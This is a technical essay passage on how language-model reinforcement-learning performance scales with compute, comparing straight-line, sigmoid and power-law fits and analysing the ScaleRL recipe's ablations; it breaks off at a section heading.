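The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the code editor company Cursor, has better evidence on this point. It plots the average score and the best of several attempts on held-out tasks, and both rise during training. Some of the tasks come from CursorBench, a benchmark that Cursor built from its engineers' coding sessions. Using held-out tasks was a good choice because Cursor shifted its training problems towards harder ones late in the run, and a curve measured on the training problems would have mixed the model's improvement with the change in difficulty.

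Some of o3's improvement over o1 may have come from a better pretrained model. Cursor's previous release avoids that uncertainty. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company scaled RL 20 times further on the same pretrained model, and that scores on its internal benchmark kept climbing. In June, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) likewise reported log-linear improvement over thousands of steps.

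Meta and Cursor both call their gains predictable, but neither announcement includes a forecast made before the run.

### The arithmetic of a straight line

Both of OpenAI's training plots have a slope of roughly 15 points per tenfold. With that slope, the line is

P = P_0 + 15 × log10(C/C_0)

where P is the pass rate in per cent, C is the RL compute, and P_0 is the pass rate at some starting compute C_0. Doubling the compute adds 4.5 points, and each single point requires 17 per cent more compute than the last. On a 15-question exam, 15 points is a little more than two questions.

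For a model that starts at 40 per cent, the costs are as follows, with its compute so far counted as 1:

| Pass rate on the line | Total RL compute | Compute added for the last 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | |
| 55% | 10 | 9 |
| 70% | 100 | 90 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 900 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 9,000 |

Raising the pass rate from 40 to 85 per cent takes 1,000 times the compute, and the last 15 points use 90 per cent of it. The line reaches 100 per cent at 10,000 times the starting compute, so it must bend by then. It must also bend at the lower end, because it reaches zero at 1/464 of the starting compute. A straight line can therefore describe only the middle of a longer curve. Ord regards both of o1's panels as the central part of an S-curve.

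Small errors in the slope greatly change the estimated compute. Ord read a slope of 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute from the o1 plot. With that slope, the same 45 points require about 530 times the compute. He read 15.5 from the o3 plot, which raises the multiple to about 800. He estimated the values by eye on charts without numbers on the compute axis, so a forecast based on these slopes could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

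### Steady progress or steeply rising cost

Developers present these lines as steady progress. OpenAI compares the o3 results to the "more compute = better performance" trend in its earlier GPT models, though the resemblance is loose because the pretraining laws describe loss, not pass rate. In a January 2025 essay quoted by Epoch AI, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that companies were early on the RL curve and that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains.

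In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Ord reads the same kind of line as a warning about cost. Most people know logarithmic axes from charts such as Moore's law, where the vertical axis is logarithmic and a straight line means exponential growth in the number of transistors. The o1 plot instead has cost on a logarithmic horizontal axis, so a straight line means that cost grows exponentially while accuracy grows by equal amounts. This makes the returns look better than they are.

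In computer science, a method whose compute needs rise exponentially is often impractical for large problems. This growth is also typical of brute force, such as trying the same thing repeatedly until it works. Ord guesses that o1 does better than brute force, but he argues that the plot can't show whether it does, because sampling many answers from ordinary models and keeping the best one produces similar straight stretches between about 20 and 80 per cent. That comparison is most relevant to the test-time panel, but the warning about the axis applies equally to RL compute.

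Both readings use the same equation, in which accuracy rises by equal amounts for equal multiples of compute. Solving it for compute gives C = C_0 × 10^((P − P_0)/15), so the compute required grows exponentially with accuracy. More data points on the same line would not favour either reading. The readings differ on how easily developers can obtain the next tenfold increase in compute, and on whether another 15 percentage points of accuracy are worth paying for.

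How fast accuracy rises over time depends on how fast compute grows. According to Epoch AI, o3 came out four months after o1 and used ten times the compute. At that rate, the thousandfold increase needed to go from 40 to 85 per cent would take a year. Epoch AI expected growth to slow to about fourfold a year once RL compute matched the total compute of the largest training runs. A tenfold increase would then take 20 months, and the same 45-point gain would take five years, although the line on the plot would be the same.

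Ord adds that the early increases were cheap only because RL started as a tiny share of total training cost. The following table applies his reasoning to successive tenfold increases, with pretraining compute counted as 1:

| RL compute before | RL compute after | Increase in total training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 10 | 5.5 times |
| 10 | 100 | 9.2 times |

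If the trend is a straight line, each row adds the same 15 points. The first row raises total training compute by 9 per cent, and the last raises it almost tenfold. Ord concluded in October 2025 that one more tenfold increase in RL compute might bring another jump in reasoning ability, but that scaling RL further would then require large increases in total compute. A few months later, Cursor reported passing the point where RL and pretraining use equal compute. It says that the post-training compute for Composer 1.5, which includes the RL, exceeded the compute used to pretrain the base model.

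This part of Ord's argument holds for any slope, but his pessimism also depends on the slope staying shallow. He links the poor returns to how little a model learns from each unit of RL compute, since a long answer may earn only one reward. But as a reader replying to a forum copy of *How Well Does RL Scale?* pointed out, if RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining for the same learning, the line would shift to the right but keep its slope. The slope would be shallower only if RL's efficiency fell faster during training than pretraining's.

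Better algorithms can also change the slope. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, Epoch AI points out that Khatri and colleagues' ScaleRL recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO on comparable benchmarks. Doubling the slope from 15 to 30 points per tenfold increase in compute would mean that going from 40 to 85 per cent took about 32 times the compute instead of 1,000 times. Epoch AI acknowledges that those runs were much smaller than the ones for o1 and o3, so the improvement may not carry over. It also suspects that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of total costs. Ord's figures may therefore describe the recipes of 2024 and early 2025 better than those in use now.

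A recipe that only saves a constant share of compute helps less. On such a line, the sixfold efficiency gain that xAI reports for Grok 4 would add 15 × log10(6), or about 12 points, at any given compute, but each further tenfold increase in compute would still add only 15 points. Ord therefore looks for a steeper slope or a higher plateau as signs of substantial progress.

OpenAI's plots show that AIME accuracy kept rising over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, which is strong evidence against the idea that RL stops helping after a short run. They can't show how many dollars or FLOP the gains required, or whether accuracy in other subjects improves at the same rate. Ord knows of no RL training curves from OpenAI for any benchmark other than AIME. He asks companies to test old and new models over overlapping ranges of compute. As he describes the o3 chart, o3's training falls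 in the order of magnitude after o1's, so the chart can't show whether o3's recipe would have beaten o1's with the same amount of RL.

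## Which curve to fit: sigmoid, power law or straight line

A developer who wants a forecast beyond the last measured point has to choose a formula for the curve. Most researchers choose among three forms, in which R is the pass rate and C is the RL compute:

| Form | Equation | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid curve | R = R_0 + (A − R_0)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B) | A, B, C_mid |
| Power law | R = A − D/C^B | A, B, D |
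| Log-linear curve | R = a + b log C | a, b |

The sigmoid starts at R_0, the pass rate before RL, which researchers usually measure instead of fitting. It approaches the asymptote A as compute grows. At the midpoint C_mid, the model has made half of the total gain, and the efficiency exponent B sets how steeply the curve rises. The power law has the same form as the pretraining law, except that the pass rate rises towards A, whereas the pretraining loss falls towards E. The log-linear curve has no asymptote.

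Khatri and colleagues chose the sigmoid for ScaleRL partly because earlier work had used similar curves for bounded measures such as accuracy. For example, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) found that several abilities that seem to appear suddenly follow a smooth sigmoid across about 100 public models. Its data points came from separate models, so they don't show that a single model follows a sigmoid during RL.

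### How the three forms are related

Let q be the share of the total gain made so far, q = (R − R_0)/(A − R_0). The sigmoid then becomes q = 1/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B), and rearranging it gives q/(1 − q) = (C/C_mid)^B. The left side is the odds of q, and its logarithm is

ln(q/(1 − q)) = B ln(C/C_mid)

The log-odds of the gain are therefore linear in log compute, with slope B, and equal zero at the midpoint. Each doubling of compute multiplies the odds by 2^B. Rahman (2026) derives this line for A = 1 in *Notes on Reward Scaling Laws*. Khatri and colleagues plot an equivalent quantity when they compare the slopes of runs with similar asymptotes.

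The example run has R_0 = 0.30, A = 0.65, B = 1.7 and C_mid = 4,000 GPU-hours. Each doubling of compute adds 1.7 × ln 2, or 1.18, to the log-odds. The last column repeats the calculation with the asymptote A wrongly set to 0.70.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate | Share of gain | Log-odds, A = 0.65 | Log-odds, A = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.330 | 9% | −2.36 | −2.50 |
| 2,000 | 0.382 | 24% | −1.18 | −1.35 |
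| 4,000 | 0.475 | 50% | 0 | −0.25 |
| 8,000 | 0.568 | 76% | 1.18 | 0.70 |
| 16,000 | 0.620 | 91% | 2.36 | 1.38 |
| 32,000 | 0.640 | 97% | 3.54 | 1.74 |
| 64,000 | 0.647 | 99% | 4.71 | 1.88 |

Far above the midpoint, (C_mid/C)^B is small. Since 1/(1 + x) is close to 1 − x for small x, the sigmoid becomes

R ≈ A − (A − R_0)(C_mid/C)^B

This is the power law with D = (A − R_0) × C_mid^B. In the example, it is within 0.003 of the sigmoid at 16,000 hours but 0.025 too low at 8,000. At the midpoint it gives 0.30, the pass rate before training, and at 2,000 hours it gives an impossible pass rate of −0.49.

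Near the midpoint the sigmoid looks straight. Its slope against ln C is (A − R_0) × B × q(1 − q), which is greatest and changes most slowly at q = 0.5. The tangent there is

R ≈ (A + R_0)/2 + ((A − R_0)B/4) × ln(C/C_mid)

In the example, this line rises by 0.103 per doubling. It stays within 0.010 of the sigmoid from 2,000 to 8,000 hours. At 16,000 hours, it gives 0.681, which is above the asymptote.

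The tangent's slope changes along the curve. In the example, it is 34 points per tenfold increase in compute at 4,000 hours and 11 points at 16,000 hours. If RL runs follow sigmoids, the slope a laboratory publishes depends on both the recipe and the part of the curve it plotted.

Far below the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters and the sigmoid reduces to

R ≈ R_0 + ((A − R_0)/C_mid^B) × C^B

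The asymptote A and the midpoint C_mid now appear only in the ratio (A − R_0)/C_mid^B. Measurements in this region can determine the ratio and B, but many pairs of A and C_mid give the same ratio.

### Why early data cannot fix the asymptote

Suppose the asymptote in the example were 1.0 instead of 0.65, with the midpoint moved to 6,014 hours to keep the ratio the same. At 1,000 hours, the original curve gives 0.330 and the new one gives 0.332. Sampling 16 answers to each of 1,000 problems, as Khatri and colleagues do, leaves a standard error of up to 0.004, so this difference could be too small to detect. At 64,000 hours, the curves give 0.647 and 0.988.

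The table of log-odds shows that a wrong asymptote bends the line, but the bend becomes clear only after the run has passed its midpoint, so detecting the error requires measurements above the midpoint. With the wrong asymptote of 0.70, the log-odds rise by 1.15 and 1.10 over the two doublings up to the midpoint, close to the correct 1.18. Above the midpoint, the rise per doubling shrinks to 0.95, 0.68, 0.35 and 0.14.

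Shen and colleagues did not rely on the sigmoid for their chess models because, they point out, the curve levels off only after very long training, and most of their runs stopped well before that. They used a log-linear curve instead, which they derived as the first-order expansion of the sigmoid around a reference amount of compute.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted both forms to two RL runs of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, one trained on mathematics and the other on mathematics and code. They scored each run on five benchmarks. On the competition-level coding problems in LiveCodeBench, the sigmoid for the mathematics run had an asymptote of 1.000, the highest value they allowed, and a midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours. The run lasted only a few thousand GPU-hours, so the data covered only the beginning of the fitted curve, and the fit is not a reliable forecast of perfect coding.

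The fit for the run trained on mathematics and code also failed on the same benchmark, but less obviously. The fitted asymptote was 0.485 with compute in GPU-hours and 0.380 with compute in training steps. Changing the unit should hardly matter, because log GPU-hours rose almost linearly with log steps. If the relation were exactly linear, the same sigmoid would fit in both units, with the same asymptote A and a rescaled B. The 10-point change therefore came from small irregularities in the data. On AIME 2024, where the run had passed its fitted midpoint of 830 hours, the two asymptotes were 0.466 and 0.458.

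The sigmoid and the straight line were also hard to tell apart by how closely they fitted the scores. R², the share of the variation in the scores that a curve accounts for, was higher for the sigmoid in seven of the ten fits and for the line in three, and the largest difference was 0.036. The line could fit better despite having fewer free parameters because Cheng, Huang and colleagues made the sigmoid start at the measured starting score and let the line start anywhere. When they continued training, the mathematics run stayed closer to the line and the mixed run levelled off more like the sigmoid.

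### ScaleRL's comparison with the power law

Khatri and colleagues compared the sigmoid with the power law on their 100,000-hour run, whose pass rate levelled off near 0.65. The power law had an asymptote of 1.0 when they fitted it to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 hours, and 0.74 when they started at 5,000 hours instead. The sigmoid's asymptote was 0.645 in both cases. The power law gave the right value only when they fitted it to late data, such as from 30,000 to 60,000 hours.

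The limits derived above explain this pattern. The sigmoid for this run has a midpoint of 10,909 hours, so the first power-law fit began at 14 per cent of the midpoint and the second at 46 per cent. Both fits included a range where the sigmoid is nearly straight or still getting steeper, and a power law cannot have that shape. At 30,000 hours, 2.75 times the midpoint, the sigmoid and the power law are close.

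The worked example shows the same failure. On a power law, each doubling of compute shrinks the distance to the asymptote by a constant factor, so the gains from successive doublings shrink by that factor too. Three points spaced by doublings are enough to calculate the factor and the asymptote:

| Points used, in GPU-hours | Gains from the two doublings | Power-law asymptote |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 | 0.093, 0.093 | None |
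| 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 | 0.093, 0.052 | 0.687 |
| 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 | 0.052, 0.020 | 0.653 |
| 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 | 0.020, 0.007 | 0.650 |

The gains in the first row are equal, so a power law fitted to those points never levels off. Adding later points and dropping early ones lowers the fitted asymptote to the true value of 0.65.

Khatri and colleagues also avoid the power law for a practical reason. It applies only above some threshold of compute, and with about 75 measurements on their longest run, they could not discard many. Their case is good for forecasts that start from the early or middle part of a run. But they give figures for the comparison from only one run, and they compare the sigmoid only with the power law, not with other curves that level off. That run also suited the sigmoid because, by 50,000 hours, it was at 4.6 times its midpoint and had made 93 per cent of the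 fitted gain, so the data had already passed the bend that determines A.

### The fitting procedure and what it builds in

Khatri and colleagues found it difficult to fit A, B and C_mid all at once, so they paired every value of A from 0.450 to 0.800, in steps of 0.005, with each of 100 evenly spaced values of C_mid between 100 and 40,000 GPU-hours. They fitted B for each pair and kept the combination with the smallest sum of squared errors.

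The grid allows asymptotes only up to 0.80, so no sigmoid fitted this way can reach 1.0, the value that the power law produced. This limit did not create the 0.645, which is well inside the range, but it could make a failed fit hard to notice in a shorter run. Cheng, Huang and colleagues let A go up to 1 and the midpoint go almost anywhere, which made it easy to see that their LiveCodeBench fit was unreliable. On the same data, the ScaleRL grid would have kept the asymptote to at most 0.80 and the midpoint to at most 40,000 hours, and the result could have looked reasonable.

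The spacing of the measurements also affects the fit. Khatri and colleagues evaluated the model every 100 steps and gave each point equal weight. If steps take about equal time, roughly half the points between 1,500 and 50,000 hours fall in the last doubling. These late points help in estimating A, but they leave the early part of the curve with little influence on the fit.

Khatri and colleagues also left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the training problems. The pass rate rose quickly and almost linearly during that time, and followed the sigmoid only afterwards. Less stable recipes sometimes stalled early or behaved erratically. They chose the cutoff by trial, since an earlier one let in noise and a later one left too few points. A developer therefore cannot use the fitted curve to predict the first phase of a run.

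To check the choice, they refitted the 100,000-hour run over other ranges:

| Range of the fit, in GPU-hours | B | A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50,000 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| 1,500 to 50,000 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 | 1.67 | 0.645 |
| 0 to 100,000 | 1.56 | 0.655 |

The asymptotes differ by less than their error margin of 0.02. However, the fits in the first three rows use data that ends at the same point, and the asymptote A depends mainly on the end of the data, so dropping early points is a weak test of A. In the only fit with later data, A was higher and the exponent was lower, so the curve was approaching a slightly higher level more slowly than the first half of the run implied.

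*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) tests the fit more strictly by removing data from the end. It fits the same sigmoid to the cumulative share of problems solved and measures compute by the number of answers generated. The fit excludes the first 100,000 answers, and both R_0 and the compute count are reset to start from that point. Removing the last 30 per cent of the data lowered the asymptote by 1.6 per cent. The paper still treats fitted curves as an additional way to compare algorithms, not a substitute for long runs.

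### A derivation from strategy selection

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (October 2026) tried to explain why RL curves look like sigmoids or straight lines. In their model of reasoning, the language model picks a strategy from a fixed list, then uses it to write an answer. RL raises the probability of strategies that lead to correct answers. To obtain a curve, they simplified the problem until only one quantity changes.

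The analysis assumes a single training problem. It also assumes that after some point in training, the chance of answering correctly with a valid strategy stays fixed, so all further progress comes from choosing valid strategies more often. It treats all valid strategies as equally probable, and does the same for invalid ones. It further assumes that the penalty for drifting from the reference model is close to zero and that updates are small enough to treat training as continuous, and it uses elapsed training time to represent compute.

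Let u be the probability of choosing a valid strategy. Under these assumptions,

du/dC = k × [u(1 − u)]²

where k is a constant. One factor of u(1 − u) comes from the learning signal, which is weak when nearly all answers earn the same reward. The other factor comes from the way a language model turns its internal scores into probabilities, which makes a probability near 0 or 1 hard to move. Learning is therefore slow at first, fastest at u = 0.5 and slow again near the end.

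The solution of this equation is S-shaped but isn't exactly the sigmoid. On a sigmoid rising from 0 to 1, the log-odds of u would have a constant slope B against log compute. If u starts at 0.1, the equation instead gives a slope of 2.0 when u reaches 0.3, 3.3 at 0.5, 2.4 at 0.9 and 1.2 at 0.99. The slope then approaches 1, and the remaining gap 1 − u shrinks in proportion to 1/C. A sigmoid fitted to the middle of such a run would have too large an exponent, so it would predict that the model closes most of the remaining gap sooner than it does.

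For a problem outside training, the change in log-odds equals the change on the training problem multiplied by the overlap between the two problems in the model's internal representation. Cheng, Huang and colleagues average over the problems in a benchmark, assuming that every overlap is positive and that training helps on every problem. They prove that a sigmoid and a log-linear curve can each approximate the benchmark score over a limited interval of u, with an error at most proportional to the square of the interval's width.

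They report that the bounds stay below 1 per cent for intervals of up to 30 percentage points, but their appendix has a counterexample. When u goes from 0.65 to 0.95 on a problem with an overlap of 1, the bound is about 4.9 points for the sigmoid and 1.75 for the line. With an overlap of 0.5, the sigmoid has the smaller bound throughout the range they plotted, so the theory does not favour either form in general.

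The theorem also gives less support to the fitted formulas than the word "derivation" suggests, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough interval, and the error of a straight line shrinks with the square of the interval's width. The new parts are the explicit bounds and the link to strategy choice. The theorem doesn't justify treating A as a limit on performance either, because the A in the approximating sigmoid may differ from the score that training finally reaches. Cheng, Huang and colleagues likewise say that the fitted asymptotes in their experiments do not establish long-run ceilings.

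### Whether a good fit is evidence for a mechanism

Very different processes can produce nearly the same curve. *EdgeBench* (2026), a ByteDance study, measured how AI agents improve while they work on a single task for 12 hours or more, with no RL training during that time. Each of the five models' average score over 134 tasks followed a sigmoid in log time, with an R² of at least 0.997. *EdgeBench* proposes that each task consists of many small parts, and that solving one part makes related parts easier. If every solved part helps every unsolved part equally, progress per unit of log time is proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the share already solved. This equation produces an exact sigmoid without assuming any choice between strategies.

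*EdgeBench* also compared several formulas on the same data. The table gives the typical error of each on a 100-point scale:

| Formula | Error in points |
|---|---|
| Sigmoid in log time | 0.390 |
| Cumulative normal curve in log time | 0.398 |
| Gompertz curve in log time | 0.402 |
| Weibull curve | 0.404 |
| Log-linear curve | 0.717 |

The straight line fits clearly worse, so the bend is real. The four S-shaped formulas differ by at most 0.014 points, too little to support one mechanism over another. Part of the smoothness comes from the measurement, because *EdgeBench* records the best score so far, which can never fall. Averaging also smooths the curve considerably. Single tasks show long plateaus and sudden jumps, and the fit improves steadily as more tasks are averaged. A pass rate averaged over 1,000 problems could likewise be smooth even if the model learned each problem abruptly.

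For RL itself, *Predictable GRPO* (2026) proposes a different account. It models training as a damped system settling into equilibrium, and one limiting case is an exponential approach to the final reward:

R = A − (A − R_0) × e^(−C/τ)

where τ sets the speed. On a logarithmic axis this curve is S-shaped too. With the same start, asymptote and halfway point as the worked example, it gives 0.475, 0.563, 0.628, 0.649 and 0.650 at 4,000, 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 hours. The sigmoid gives 0.475, 0.568, 0.620, 0.640 and 0.647, so the two never differ by as much as 0.01 at these points. The largest difference, about 0.026, comes near 1,200 hours, which is in the part of the run that ScaleRL's fits leave out.

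Zheng and colleagues consider predictive power the most important value of a scaling law and center their study on testing it. But a successful prediction supports the shape of the curve more than any particular cause. The sigmoid and the exponential above would give nearly the same forecast from 16,000 to 32,000 hours, so both could pass the test. Testing the mechanism would require measuring its parts separately, for example by estimating the overlap between problems and using it to predict B before fitting the curve.

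Cheng, Huang and colleagues found some direct evidence that RL changes the choice of strategy. They sorted answers to 240 questions by the method used and found that the average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 before RL to 2.66 after it. About 13 per cent of the answers after RL used a method that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. These results are consistent with RL shifting probability between strategies. However, the study compared only the base model and the model after 200 steps, so the results cannot show whether the probability of choosing a valid strategy followed the predicted curve in between.

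## Final level and speed of approach as separate quantities

A developer choosing between two recipes wants to know how high each can raise the pass rate and how much compute that takes. The asymptote A of a fitted sigmoid gives the final pass rate, while the midpoint C_mid and the exponent B together give the speed of approach. A recipe can approach its asymptote quickly even if that asymptote is a low one, so the recipe that leads at 4,000 GPU-hours may be behind at 16,000.

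### Reading the three parameters

Solving the sigmoid for compute gives the amount needed to make a share q of the total gain:

C = C_mid × (q/(1 − q))^(1/B)

Reaching 90 per cent of the gain takes 9^(1/B) times as much compute as C_mid, which is 3 times if B is 2, 4.3 times if B is 1.5 and 9 times if B is 1. A higher B also makes the start slower. The first 10 per cent of the gain takes a third of C_mid if B is 2, but only a ninth if B is 1. If two curves differ only in B, they cross at the midpoint, and the one with the higher B is lower until then.

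A curve with an earlier midpoint (C_mid) can still take longer to approach its final level if its exponent (B) is lower. Khatri and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and code together and fitted a curve to each subject. Code had the earlier midpoint, 1,675 GPU-hours against 2,896 for mathematics, but its exponent was 1.09 against 2.05. By the formula, the model made 90 per cent of its fitted gain in mathematics by about 8,500 GPU-hours and in code by about 12,600.

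C_mid also depends on the unit of compute. If faster chips halve the GPU-hours for every training step, C_mid halves and the whole curve moves left on the logarithmic axis, while A and B stay the same.

### Two recipes whose curves cross

Suppose recipes X and Y both start from a model with a pass rate of 0.30. X has A = 0.55, B = 2 and C_mid = 2,000 GPU-hours. Y has A = 0.65, B = 1.5 and C_mid = 5,000 GPU-hours.

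| GPU-hours | Pass rate with X | Pass rate with Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.350 | 0.329 |
| 2,000 | 0.425 | 0.371 |
| 4,000 | 0.500 | 0.446 |
| 8,000 | 0.535 | 0.534 |
| 16,000 | 0.546 | 0.598 |
| 32,000 | 0.549 | 0.630 |

X leads by 5 points at 4,000 hours, the curves meet just after 8,000, and Y leads by 5 points at 16,000. X approaches 0.55 but never reaches it, while Y passes 0.55 at about 9,200 hours.

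Comparing B and C_mid directly would be misleading here. The slope depends on the size of the total gain as well as on B, so Y, despite its lower exponent, gains about 30 points per tenfold increase in compute at its midpoint, slightly more than the 29 that X gains at its own. C_mid marks half of each recipe's own gain, which is a pass rate of 0.425 for X and 0.475 for Y. Y needs 2.5 times as much compute as X to reach its midpoint, but 1.7 times as much to reach 0.425, which it does after about 3,400 hours.

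Khatri and colleagues advise developers to raise A before working on B and C_mid. They write in their ICLR slides, "Cannot fix a low-ceiling recipe by training for longer!" This advice suits a developer who plans to train well past the crossing, but X is the better choice for someone with only 4,000 GPU-hours, whatever the asymptotes are.

It is hardest to tell which recipe has the higher A early in training, when knowing would be most useful. At 4,000 hours, X has made 80 per cent of its gain, whereas Y has made only 42 per cent and has not reached its midpoint. A developer who stops both runs there can estimate A fairly well for X but poorly for Y, which would soon have overtaken X.

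### Changing one setting at a time

Khatri and colleagues used the fitted parameters to assemble ScaleRL. They started with an 8-billion-parameter model already trained to imitate worked solutions, and a baseline recipe close to GRPO. Most test runs lasted 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, because some recipes, including the baseline, became unstable after that. They chose the asynchronous set-up first, then tested six other settings. When the options differed in A, they chose the one with the higher value, and otherwise they chose the more efficient one.

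| Setting | Baseline | ScaleRL | Effect of the change on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous set-up | Generation and training alternate | Both run continuously | Similar A, much higher B |
| Loss type | DAPO | CISPO | Much higher A |
| Precision of the logits | Standard | FP32 | A rises from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Loss averaging | Each answer counts equally | Each prompt counts equally | Higher A |
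| Advantage normalisation | Within each prompt | Across the batch | Little difference |
| Zero-variance prompts | Count towards the batch | Dropped | Higher A |
| Prompts with a pass rate of 0.9 or more | Stay in the training set | Removed for good | Higher A |

In the alternating set-up, the trainers make several updates on each large set of answers. In PipelineRL, ScaleRL's continuous set-up, the generators receive new parameters even in the middle of an answer. Less idle time, which Khatri and colleagues give as the reason for the higher B, can't be the whole explanation, because removing a constant share of the waiting would lower C_mid and leave B unchanged. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025), a newsletter article on the study, reports that such methods raise throughput more than fourfold, which by itself would cut C_mid to less than a quarter of its value. A change in B suggests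 that the model also learns differently. In their appendix, Khatri and colleagues suggest a plausible reason, which is that the answers are fresher when the trainers use them, so training stays closer to on-policy.

The loss is the formula that turns advantages into updates, and DAPO, CISPO and GSPO differ in how they treat stale answers. If a token in a correct answer is now 1.4 times as probable as when the model generated it, DAPO, with an upper limit of 1.26 on this ratio, leaves the token out of the update. CISPO weights the token by the ratio and caps the weight at a high value, such as 4, so the token still contributes. GSPO calculates a single ratio for the whole answer. Both CISPO and GSPO reached a much higher A than DAPO, and CISPO was slightly ahead of GSPO late in training.

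DAPO's asymptote, A, also depends heavily on its upper limit. Khatri and colleagues obtained an A of 0.530 with a limit of 1.26 and 0.480 with 1.27. For CISPO, they tried caps of 4, 5 and 8 and found no significant difference. A single value of A for DAPO therefore describes one setting of the limit, and a developer who chooses a bad setting could wrongly conclude that the algorithm itself is poor.

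The generators and the trainers run different software, so they can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when their parameters are identical. These discrepancies distort the ratio that the loss uses. The developers of MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, had traced the largest discrepancies to the layer that produces the logits, which are the scores that the model converts into token probabilities. They reduced the discrepancies by calculating that layer in 32-bit numbers (FP32) in both the generators and the trainers. When Khatri and colleagues adopted this fix, A rose by 9 points, but efficiency did not improve.

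The loss averaging method determines how much weight long answers get. If a prompt has one answer of 1,000 tokens and another of 9,000, weighting the answers equally gives each token in the short answer nine times the weight of a token in the long one. Averaging by prompt gives all 10,000 tokens the same weight and gives every prompt the same total weight. Averaging over all tokens in the batch gives prompts with long answers more influence. Of the three methods, averaging by prompt had the highest A.

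The last two changes in the table concern prompts that no longer teach the model much. Counting zero-variance prompts towards the batch dilutes the average gradient of the others. Removing easy prompts saves the compute used to answer them, since a problem the model has mastered usually stays easy.

### Comparison with four published recipes

Khatri and colleagues also compared ScaleRL with recipes based on four published reports. They ran all of them on their own 8-billion-parameter model and fitted a sigmoid to each.

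| Recipe | Loss type | Asynchronous set-up | Loss averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | GRPO, band of 0.8 to 1.2 | Alternating | By answer |
| Qwen 2.5 | DAPO, band of 0.8 to 1.26 | Alternating | By prompt |
| Magistral | DAPO | PipelineRL | By prompt |
| MiniMax | CISPO, with FP32 logits | Alternating | By prompt |
| ScaleRL | CISPO, with FP32 logits | PipelineRL | By prompt |

ScaleRL had the highest asymptote, 0.61. When Khatri and colleagues trained each recipe for longer, the stable ones, such as ScaleRL and MiniMax, stayed close to their extrapolated curves. The DeepSeek recipe became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours.

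To make the comparison fairer, they gave the Qwen and MiniMax recipes larger batches of 1,280 answers and dropped the zero-variance prompts. Replacing those prompts, as DAPO does, would have left some of their generators waiting for others. For the Qwen recipe, they checked that more than ScaleRL's 768 answers remained.

ScaleRL still had an advantage, because Khatri and colleagues had chosen its settings based on results with this model and this collection of problems. They left the DeepSeek recipe's clipping range at its published values, although they had found that the upper limit of the range changes the final level reached with this type of loss. The comparison is good evidence that recipes can end at different levels on the same model. It is weaker evidence of how the companies' own runs would have compared, since those used other models, other data and settings tuned for those models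 and data.

### Removing one setting at a time

The tests described so far show what each change adds to a weak recipe. Khatri and colleagues also tested what each contributes to the full recipe, ScaleRL, by switching back one setting at a time and training each variant for 16,000 GPU-hours. They tried the alternating set-up, the DAPO loss, standard precision, averaging by answer, normalisation within prompts and a batch that includes zero-variance prompts. Another variant used a penalty to control answer length.

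All the variants had almost the same asymptote (A) as ScaleRL, with differences inside the error margin of 0.02. This was true even of the variants that used the DAPO loss or standard precision, which had made a large difference to A in the earlier tests. The variants differed mainly in efficiency (B), which was 2.01 for ScaleRL with its CISPO loss and 1.77 with DAPO.

One likely explanation is that several changes repair the same fault. Under DAPO, a numerical discrepancy can push a token's ratio out of the band, which removes the token's gradient. FP32 makes these discrepancies smaller. CISPO never discards a token, so a discrepancy only slightly changes the token's weight. A recipe that already has one of these repairs therefore gains less from the other. The results fit this explanation well, since FP32 alone raised the baseline's asymptote from 0.52 to 0.61, the same as the complete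 recipe's. Reverting both the loss and the precision in ScaleRL would test this directly, but Khatri and colleagues reverted only one setting at a time.

The first tests were short, which may also have exaggerated the differences in A. The fits leave out the first 1,500 hours, and measurements came every 100 training steps, or roughly 150 hours, so a 4,000-hour run supplied about 17 measurements to fit three free parameters. If a run flattens because it is becoming unstable, the fitted sigmoid will have a low asymptote, and a change that keeps the run stable would then appear to raise A.

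Unstable runs make final levels hard to compare by any method. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) fits sigmoids to its stable runs, but for runs that don't follow one it uses the highest score observed within the compute budget or before the collapse. This avoids a meaningless fit, but ranking these peaks alongside fitted asymptotes puts unstable recipes at a disadvantage. A peak is a measured score, while the asymptote of a run that is still rising is a forecast above any score measured in that run.

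Khatri and colleagues argue against leaving the seemingly redundant settings at their defaults, because a setting that makes little difference in one recipe may provide stability that becomes decisive with another model or at a larger scale. They repeated the FP32 test on Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model from Meta, and training went better with the fix than without it. For CISPO, they cite its higher B and how little its results depend on the cap.

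This is a good reason to keep the settings, but it doesn't mean that they raise the final level. Khatri and colleagues are not entirely consistent about which settings do. Their abstract lists loss averaging and the removal of easy prompts among the choices that mainly affect efficiency, although both raised A in the first tests. The abstract also puts the asynchronous set-up in this group, but the appendix calls it one of the few choices that shift the asymptote. In the longer runs, switching back either the set-up or the averaging hardly changed A, which supports the abstract on both. Their conference slides still credit the loss and FP32 with a higher asymptote, which is true for the baseline but not for the full recipe on the 8-billion-parameter model.

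### Which differences exceed the noise

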